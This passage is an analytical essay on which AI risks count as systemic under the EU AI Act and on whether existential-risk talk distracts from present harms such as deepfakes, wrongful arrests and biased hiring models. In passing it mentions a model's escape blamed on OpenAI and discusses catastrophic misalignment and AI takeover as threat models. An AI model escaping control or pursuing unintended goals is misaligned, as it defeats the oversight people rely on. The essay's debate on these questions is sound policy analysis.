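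The second description is reasonable, but it can be stretched until every injustice counts as a breakdown of some system. It is better to state explicitly which narrower system is meant. Here, mortgage lending to immigrants has stopped, so the risk is systemic. If the same model only raised immigrants' interest rates by half a percentage point, the discrimination would be unjust and probably illegal, but lending would continue, so the risk would not be systemic.

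Under the AI Act, the question about discrimination is instead whether the most advanced models make it much worse. Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence. Larger models with suitable training show less of some explicit biases, such as openly hostile statements. But implicit bias, such as associating men's names with careers and women's with the home, seems to increase with model size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families.

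They conclude that discrimination at scale does qualify, partly because companies use advanced models so widely. That part of the argument is weak, because wide use shows that a bias will affect many people, but not that the bias is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Better models generally make fewer false statements. One older study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. On the reading of "specific" that they think prevails, a risk that shrinks as models improve is hard to count as systemic.

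They see one narrow exception to this, because a better model's mistakes may be more convincing. For example, an old chatbot might get 100 answers in 1,000 wrong, but readers act on only 10 of them because the others look silly. A newer one might get 20 wrong, and readers act on 15. The newer model would then do more harm with fewer mistakes, though this depends on how people read the answers.

Under the strict definition, the scale of AI falsehoods matters less than what they affect. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This seriously wronged him, but Hacker and colleagues accept that such cases may not be systemic if they remain exceptional. They are more worried about falsehoods that destroy trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court.

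Disruption of the courts is a good candidate for a systemic AI risk because courts are a distinct system with a definite job. If lawyers filed so many AI-invented precedents that judges had to check every citation by hand, a case that now takes a month might take a year, and people with urgent claims would stop going to court. That would meet the strict definition, but a few such filings would not, because courts can punish the lawyers responsible and keep working.

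### Grok's sexual deepfakes

Grok, an AI chatbot on the social network X, produced sexual images of real people without their consent on a large scale, and the controversy also involved sexual images of children. Hacker and colleagues call this a "nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises when a company combines a model with a platform.

The combination removes the steps between making an image and spreading it. A man who uses a separate program to undress a colleague in a photograph still has to find the program, save the picture and post it somewhere. On X he can make the image where her friends and employer may see it, and the platform's recommendations can show it to strangers. Hacker and colleagues call this "horizontal" spread among users, whereas the AI Act's definition is mainly about "vertical" spread along the value chain.

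The case fits most of their criteria well. It involved many images, people can keep copies after X deletes the originals, and a platform's recommendations can spread harm in ways that are hard to predict. Collective harm is less certain, but if women stopped posting photographs or taking part in public debate because anyone could turn their pictures into pornography, the damage would go well beyond the people in the images.

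The case fails the last step of the strict test because X and the wider public debate continued to function. Evidence that women were leaving public life in large numbers would change this conclusion, since a forum that drives out half the population no longer functions as it should. Without such evidence, the case is better described as a very large number of grave individual wrongs.

It probably fails the AI Act's definition too, because less advanced image generators can also make such images. In any case, under Recital 118 of the Act, the Digital Services Act largely governs the risks of models that are part of a very large platform. If the platform already manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, regulators presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

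The victims still have legal protection even though the harm meets neither definition, because the Digital Services Act and the EU's ban on AI systems for making such images apply.

### A single attacker with a weapon

Suppose a man uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded stadium, killing 8,000 people. How to classify the attack is a separate question from how much current models would help him.

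The attack would be catastrophic, but it fails the strict test. One release causes all the deaths, and no survivor goes on to cause another attack. The nearest hospitals are overwhelmed for some days, but the country's hospitals, banks and government still work. The attack also fits none of Hacker and colleagues' four levels, since the attacker needs only one model and does not depend on anyone else using it. The result on their criteria is unclear, because the deaths are numerous and irreversible but no failure cascades through a connected system.

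Someone could object that the local hospitals are also a system, and that they stopped working. This is a weakness in the strict test, because almost any disaster can be called systemic if the system is small enough. The best protection is to specify which system is at issue before looking at the damage. A health minister who asks whether the national hospital system could collapse will get a different answer from a mayor who asks about one district, and both answers can be right.

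If the same man instead releases a contagious virus, the illness spreads from person to person. Patients fill the hospitals, nurses fall ill, and people with heart attacks cannot get treatment. The national hospital system could stop working, so this risk is systemic as well as catastrophic.

The AI Act's Code of Practice puts both attacks under the same specified risk. This makes sense for a developer, whose first task in both cases is to stop the model from giving dangerous help. A health ministry has more reason to separate them, because it can prepare for a pandemic with spare hospital beds and vaccines, but these would do little for the people in the stadium.

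### The verdicts compared

The AI Act verdicts in this table use the reading of "specific" under which a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it much greater.

| Case | System at stake | Way of spreading | Strict sense | AI Act sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack on software that many banks share | Payments and banking | Common exposure, then perhaps a bank run | Yes | Yes, if the newest models help much more |
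| Crash in AI shares and debt | Supply of credit | Linked debts and forced sales | Yes, if lending dries up | No |
| Ten employers with one hiring model | Labour market | Common exposure | No | Probably not |
| Discrimination at scale | Varies, such as mortgage lending to immigrants | Common exposure | Only if a service nearly stops for a group | Disputed |
| False statements at scale | Courts, for example | Common exposure | Only if the courts can no longer cope | Probably not |
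| Grok's sexual deepfakes | Public debate | Sharing and recommendations on X | No, on present evidence | Probably not |
| Nerve agent in a stadium | No national system | None | No | Yes, if the newest models help much more |
| Contagious virus | National hospital system | From person to person | Yes, if hospitals are overwhelmed | Yes, if the newest models help much more |

The attack on banks can be systemic under both the strict definition and the AI Act's, while Grok's deepfakes are probably systemic under neither. The crash could be systemic only under the strict definition, and the nerve agent only under the AI Act's. A developer could therefore assess every systemic risk that the AI Act requires without looking at the debts that worry Bailey, and a bank supervisor could do excellent work without considering nerve agents.

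## The case for putting immediate harms first

Whether a risk is systemic does not determine how urgent it is. Grok's sexual deepfakes probably meet neither definition of systemic risk, but many researchers would address them before a pandemic virus that nobody has made. These researchers agree that AI's present harms should come first but disagree about how seriously to take possible catastrophes.

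### Who holds the view

Some proponents treat the worst catastrophes as close to fiction. Gebru and colleagues described the "powerful digital minds" of the 2023 pause letter as "imaginary". Emily Bender, one of the four, went further in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna for Scientific American. They wrote that large language models have no ability to reason, and that people who warn of doom rely on "junk science" from company laboratories. The claim about reasoning is hard to defend given what the agents of 2026 can do. But the harms they listed, such as wrongful arrests, do not depend on it, because a program that cannot reason can still cause them.

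Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who blamed OpenAI for its model's escape, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. One of her reasons is that she expects a superintelligent system to care about human values. She took the same side in a 2023 public debate, where she argued that people in the 1960s had also thought human-level AI was close, according to a critic's summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. That failed prediction is a good reason to distrust anyone's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, but it is poor evidence about what today's models can do.

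Marcus is harder to classify. He denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus does expect it to kill people and thinks that letting companies police themselves is not enough.

Others rank catastrophe lower without ruling it out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AI spreads gradually and people stay in control of it, as with earlier technologies, then bias, job losses and inequality are "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

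Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face-analysis software, told Strickland in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* that the "x-risk" (usually short for existential risk) she worries about is the risk of "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. In an extract from her book that *MIT Technology Review* published and AIPressRoom reposted, she adds that she does not oppose efforts to prevent fatal AI systems.

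| Critic | On catastrophe from AI | What to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Bender | Imaginary, as far as rogue superintelligence goes | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power |
| Melanie Mitchell | Very unlikely | Problems that are important now |
| Marcus | No extinction by 2030, but some deaths | Harms already happening, with regulation from outside the industry |
| Ball | Extinction is a fantasy | Fraud, images of child abuse, breaches of copyright, political deepfakes |
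| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse is a real danger, rogue AI a speculative one | Bias, job losses, inequality, loss of trust |
| Buolamwini | Worth preventing | False arrests, denial of care, housing and work, autonomous weapons |
| Mollick | Worth worrying about | Jobs, schools |

Mollick's list is the least gloomy. He told Mills that AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor, and that governments should encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He complains, in part, that people worried about doom neglect AI's benefits.

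### The harm so far

The largest figures for immediate harms concern sexual deepfakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up. Its definition of "sexualised" includes images of people in swimwear, and the estimate does not show how many images depicted real people who had not consented. Using surveys in eleven countries, UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

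Few wrongful arrests based on face-recognition matches are known, but reporters have documented them in detail. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight Americans arrested this way. Buolamwini names three in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023): Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. Parks spent about ten days in jail in New Jersey. Police in Georgia held Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell suspects that software identified them.

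Much of the evidence on discrimination comes from experiments. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington (2024) put names typical of different groups on the same CVs and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured white-sounding names in 85% of the tests and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. These results are strong evidence that the models are biased, but the experiment did not measure how many people missed out on a job because of them.

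The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 recorded more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4% of all losses in the report. These figures could be too low, because people who send money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, or too high, because other victims may blame AI for fraud that a human caller could have managed alone.

None of these totals can be calculated from a list of incidents. The best-known list, the AI Incident Database, takes its entries from news reports, so Narayanan and Kapoor warn that its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. The database also groups reports about the same event under one number, so a single false arrest can count as much as a week in which a chatbot digitally undresses thousands of women. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the database, gives 362 incidents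 for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The rise could reflect more harm, more AI in use, or more reporters covering AI.

### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. AI's part in their deaths is disputed.

American forces were using Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that helps officers find and choose targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's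 Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Several explanations would fit these reports. The software might have used old data and so proposed the school as a target. Officers might instead have chosen the target themselves from the same data, but at a pace that left nobody time to check. Or AI might have made no difference, and a slower army with the same data would have hit the same building. Better data in the software would help in the first case, and a limit on the pace of strikes would help in the second. In the third, the remedy would not be a rule about AI.

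Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, counts AI war machines among the things that talk of apocalypse leads people to ignore. Minab supports her insofar as the deaths are real and military AI is in use. But anyone who cites it as a known harm of AI is relying on an inference that investigators have not yet publicly confirmed.

### Known harms and hypothetical ones

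The most common argument for putting immediate harms first concerns knowledge:

1. There is good evidence that AI systems are doing serious harm now.
2. Nobody knows whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.
3. Dangers that certainly exist should come before dangers that may not.
4. So immediate harms should come first.

The first premise is true of deepfakes and false arrests, but less clearly true of some other harms the critics want to put first. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes the erosion of social trust, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's long reply to them, points out that nobody is sure whether AI will make trust worse or better. The Project, which expects very fast progress in AI, thinks worse is more likely, but that is also a forecast. The premise therefore covers fewer harms than most critics have in mind.

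For the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor define a risk as "speculative" if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and more observations settled the matter. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation today can show whether one will break out. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals that people never intended, as speculative, like the asteroid risk.

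The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle that question too.

The objection shows that estimates for nuclear war are shaky, but nuclear war still differs from an AI takeover. Nuclear weapons exist, so a nuclear war is clearly possible, whereas people dispute whether an AI could take over the world. However, the second premise holds only for an AI takeover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

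The third premise is the weakest. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that predicting one here required too many unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks the second school mistook great uncertainty for safety, and that people are now making the same mistake about AI. It admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

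Buolamwini states the premise most boldly when she writes that existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real. But a threat can be real without being more dangerous than a hypothetical one. Kitchen fires happen every day and a full nuclear war has never happened, yet people don't generally consider kitchen fires the greater danger.

The response to the asteroid YR4 suggests a more moderate rule. While the risk was speculative, nobody evacuated any cities, but astronomers kept tracking the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI's risks. So the argument from knowledge is a reason to avoid very expensive precautions against rogue AI until there is better evidence, but not to stop looking for it.

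### Harms that people can fix and check

A second argument is about what effort can achieve:

1. People know how to reduce many present harms.
2. They can measure whether a remedy has worked.
3. Neither is true of hypothetical catastrophes.
4. Effort should go where it will make a difference that someone can check.
5. So immediate harms should come first.

Buolamwini's work is the best support for the first two premises. In 2018 she and Gebru tested programs from three companies that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but on darker-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong 21% of the time and those of IBM and the Chinese company Face++ about 35% of the time. When she and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, the error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. She told Strickland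 that resistance and scrutiny can bring change, which in this case can be measured from published results.

False arrests have a plausible remedy as well. When Detroit settled a lawsuit over one in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition match. The rule costs little, and a court can check whether officers follow it.

Other present harms are much harder to stop. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for images of child abuse, found 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Making the videos was already a crime in Britain. Anyone who has downloaded an image generator can run it at home, and regulators cannot recall the downloaded copies.

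The third premise is only partly true. To defend against biological attacks without restricting AI, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders better and that governments ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with the help of AI. An inspector could send fifty suppliers a disguised order for parts of a dangerous virus and count how many fill it, which is as easy to check as an error rate on photographs. The premise is much closer to the truth for superintelligence, since Hubinger, who works on controlling it, wrote that his company had no plan yet.

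Even where the first three premises hold, the fourth goes too far. A health service that funded only work with results it could measure within a year would pay for hearing aids but not for dementia research. Ease of checking is a good reason to prefer one remedy over another for the same harm, but it should count for less when the choice is between harms of very different sizes.

### People whom AI is wronging now

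Buolamwini writes that the people falsely arrested because of AI include "others whose names may never make headlines". Naming Reid and Parks is part of her argument, which has to do with what people are owed:

1. AI systems are wronging particular people today.
2. Those responsible owe these people an end to the wrong, and some redress.
3. The hope of sparing other people a larger harm later does not cancel that debt.
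4. So immediate harms should come first.

This argument does not depend on numbers. If the police jail an innocent man, they cannot justify keeping him there by saying that the paperwork would take time away from preparing for a pandemic. The first three premises seem right, and they explain why many critics find comparisons of death tolls irrelevant.

The conclusion is too broad, though, because this kind of obligation falls on whoever caused the harm. The Georgia police owe Reid something for arresting him, but a foundation with €10 million to give away did not arrest him and has no such obligation to meet before it spends the money on vaccines.

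The argument also supports redress better than prevention. A law against sexual deepfakes mostly protects future victims, such as a girl whose classmates will make one of her next spring. She is as anonymous today as the victims of a future pandemic, so if anonymity does not make her matter less, it does not make them matter less either.

Catastrophes may also threaten people alive today. Gebru and colleagues link the pause letter to longtermism, the view that the very long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and to dreams of trillions of digital people. But Hubinger's forecast is about the next ten years. If he is right, most of the victims are alive now, and Reid and Parks are among those at risk. When Coxon resigned, he accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ball. Someone who gambles with another person's life without asking arguably wrongs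 them even if no harm results. On that view, building an AI that really is dangerous is itself an immediate wrong.

### Who should choose which dangers count

The last of the four arguments concerns power:

1. The people who build AI have money and reputation at stake in which of its dangers the public worries about.
2. They have had great influence over that choice.
3. People with such interests should not set the public's priorities.
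4. So the priority they have given to existential risk should lapse, and immediate harms should come first.

Ball argues that the AI industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate" and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He cites Bender's complaint about who is presented as an expert in the news. Gebru and colleagues also distrust academics, because many depend on Silicon Valley money. They want the people AI affects most to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists and gig workers.

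The first and third premises are hard to deny. The second is partly true, but the fear of AI is older than today's AI companies, and some who share it, like Hinton, gave up jobs in the industry. Builders also disagree with one another. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the speculation about its future powers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere took a similar position. If builders should not choose which dangers count, Clegg's preference for immediate harms deserves no more weight than Hubinger's fear of extinction.

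A selfish motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a landlord who wants to empty a building tells the tenants that there is a gas leak. His motive is a reason to call an independent engineer, but it isn't evidence about whether there is a leak. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI's builders may have selfish reasons for their warnings but still think that dismissing the warnings could be catastrophic.

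What the argument does support is a change in who decides. Independent security specialists are one group to ask, and those who spoke to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. But people outside the industry might still decide that catastrophes come first. (Whether talk of catastrophe in fact draws effort away from present harms is a separate question.)

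### The reply from expected value

People who put catastrophes first mostly answer by multiplying probability by severity. Even a 0.1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. Wrongful arrests do not approach that scale of harm, and Hubinger's estimate of the chance is a hundred times higher. A critic who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely therefore still has to explain why preventing it should wait. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a reply to Melanie Mitchell, argues that the crucial question is whether the chance is more like 10% or vanishingly small, and that no fact about people misusing today's AI can settle this. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concludes that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

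The figure of eight million is not yet a reason to do anything in particular, because it measures the danger and not what a given remedy would achieve. What matters for a decision is

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × number of people at risk.

Suppose a programme would cut the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099%. With eight billion people at risk, that reduction of one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation. The reply is so powerful because even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs almost any immediate harm.

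**Invented probabilities.** The critics' first answer is that the 0.1% comes from nowhere. An insurer bases its figures on past car accidents and a poker player on the rules of the game, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes offer neither kind of basis. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula that shows where the guessing happens:

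risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance that the dangerous event occurs, the exposure is the value of what it puts at risk, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. For extinction, the exposure is at least everyone alive, and it is the only one of the three that anyone can count. If the chance of a hostile superintelligence is 10%, and 1% of such machines would kill everyone, multiplying the three gives the familiar eight million expected deaths. If only one in a million would, the result is 800. Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how the killing would work is about the vulnerability.

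Benthall adds that mundane losses are much more likely. That is true, but the multiplication already accounts for the low probability of catastrophe. As the AI Futures Project pointed out about Covid, a person who refuses to guess at the chance of a disaster, and then does nothing, is acting as if the chance were zero. So this answer weakens any claim that catastrophe must come first, but it does not show that catastrophe should come last.

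Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone knows which policies would lower the risk. Licences that keep powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.02. On average it raises the probability by 0.002 points, which comes to 160,000 extra expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The number of people at risk magnifies the harm from a bad policy as much as the benefit from a good one.

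In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They conclude that a restriction aimed at harm nobody has yet seen needs a stronger justification than one aimed at harm that has happened.

This is the most useful of the three answers because it distinguishes between policies instead of rejecting them all. Some measures look sensible whichever side is right. Both the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies". The doubt about remedies applies fully only to measures such as banning downloadable models, which might reduce one danger but worsen another.

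**Duties to present victims.** The third answer is that some obligations do not belong in an expected-value calculation. A judge ruling on a false arrest does not first ask whether the court's budget could be expected to save more lives if spent on virus research. But this answer works only for people who have such duties. Governments do not owe most of their research spending to anyone in particular, and expected value is a reasonable guide for that money, at least where the probabilities have some basis.

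### Ranking by urgency and ranking by size

Putting a harm "first" can mean treating it as the most important or addressing it soonest, and the most important harm isn't always the one to address soonest. An emergency doctor sets a broken leg before treating a slow-growing cancer, although the cancer is more dangerous, because a week's delay would make the leg much worse and the cancer hardly any worse. Urgency depends on how much worse a delay would make the harm, which is different from both how large the harm is and when it happens.

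Suppose a country has one team of experts and two problems. Sexual deepfakes harm 50,000 people a year, and the team could stop them after one year's work. Eight years from now, criminals will be able to make a pandemic virus, and each year without defences after that will bring an expected one million deaths. Which job the team should do first depends on how long the defences take to build.

| Time to build the defences | Deepfakes first | Virus first |
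|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Defences ready after 4 years, in good time | 150,000 more deepfake victims, and nothing gained |
| 8 years | Defences ready after 9 years, at a cost of one million expected deaths | 400,000 more deepfake victims, but defences ready in time |

Both rows compare the same two harms, the deepfakes and the virus. In the top row, the deepfakes should come first, even though the team is certain that the virus is worse. In the bottom row, the virus should come first, even though it is eight years away and the deepfakes are happening now.

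The AI Futures Project gives examples of slow remedies that people wish they had started earlier, such as building nuclear power stations to limit climate change and using antibiotics sparingly to slow the spread of resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that work started too early may prepare for the wrong thing. They argue that someone preparing for the future at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about factories, but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

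This explains how some critics and their opponents can share a moral outlook and still disagree. Hubinger thinks extinction could come within ten years and knows of no plan to prevent it, so he sees the problem as urgent as well as enormous. Marcus also expects superintelligence eventually, but not soon. He could agree that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still want deepfakes dealt with this year.

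## Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms

The team of experts in that example could do only one job at a time. According to the distraction argument, the public, newspapers, donors and lawmakers are similarly limited, so attention to extinction takes attention away from harms such as wrongful arrests. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mollick's complaint to Mills in 2026 was a version of the same argument.

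The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is about cause and effect. It could be true or false whether or not the danger of extinction is real.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews and put them into premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
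   - Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies frame the debate around future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts people from those harms.

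They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether the effect would lead anyone to neglect present harms. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, several of which are now out of date.

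They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which both excited investors and made more people worry about extinction. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

The stock market has since provided a rough test of whether such warnings work as advertising. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in AI development, and other AI leaders backed him. If the warnings worked as advertising, AI shares should have risen. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that on Monday morning the chip maker Nvidia fell more than 3% and an index of chip companies fell almost 6%. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%, perhaps because a slowdown would let them spend less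 on data centres.

This is only weak evidence against the hype theory, because oil had passed $108 a barrel that day and investors expected higher interest rates. Amodei had also asked for a slowdown, which could hurt chip makers even if a simple warning about AI's power would have helped them.

On the influence of executives, Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long influenced policy too, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) adds that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or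 a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear to protect themselves. But sincere warnings can take up as much news coverage as cynical ones. Lennard argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that their warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The timing shows that the warnings could have helped the companies, but it doesn't show that they weakened the opposition.

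Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies frame the debate around the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The same year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting risks to regulators, which suggests it preferred silence to discussing catastrophic risks. This part of their reply is less convincing now, because in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly warning about future dangers. Swoboda and colleagues had already accepted in their paper that such warnings could cause some distraction if they were abstract and played down present harms.

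Their method also has a gap. Disproving the four effects would not disprove the conclusion, because people could be distracted in some other way. For example, an editor with one technology reporter might send her to a conference on superintelligence instead of a trial about a false arrest, without any executive or politician influencing the choice. It is therefore better to look directly at whether public concern, news coverage, money and law are being diverted.

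### Public concern

The best evidence about public concern comes from experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

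Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a few opening lines. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

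The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three measures.

The headlines about existential threats did change people's minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If worry about one danger pushes out worry about another, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate risks. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found:

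| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
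| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at that threshold chance alone would produce about three or four false alarms (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they adjusted the values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

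Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses significance. With a fall of that size, someone who would otherwise rate the impact of immediate harms at 7.5 would rate it at about 7.1 after reading about extinction.

The third experiment did not repeat this result, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 puts the true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4 points. That makes a large fall unlikely among Americans, but it included no Britons. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, and the wording in its text, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is more careful.

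Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Strangely, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too coarse to distinguish the end of humanity from widespread job losses. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

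The experiments cannot show what happens over years of headlines, or when an article about extinction replaces one about false arrests. They also cannot show what happens to lobbying or budgets. A senator might be just as worried about deepfakes as before and still spend her committee's only hearing on AI asking about superintelligence. The 2026 research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions divert funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

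People who worry about a risk also don't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If so, these campaigns probably drew few volunteers away from other causes, at least before the autumn of 2026.

### News coverage

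Most reporting on AI's dangers has not been about extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned negative impacts of AI and sorted the impacts into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

| Category | Share of articles |
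|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and child abuse material | 8.3% |
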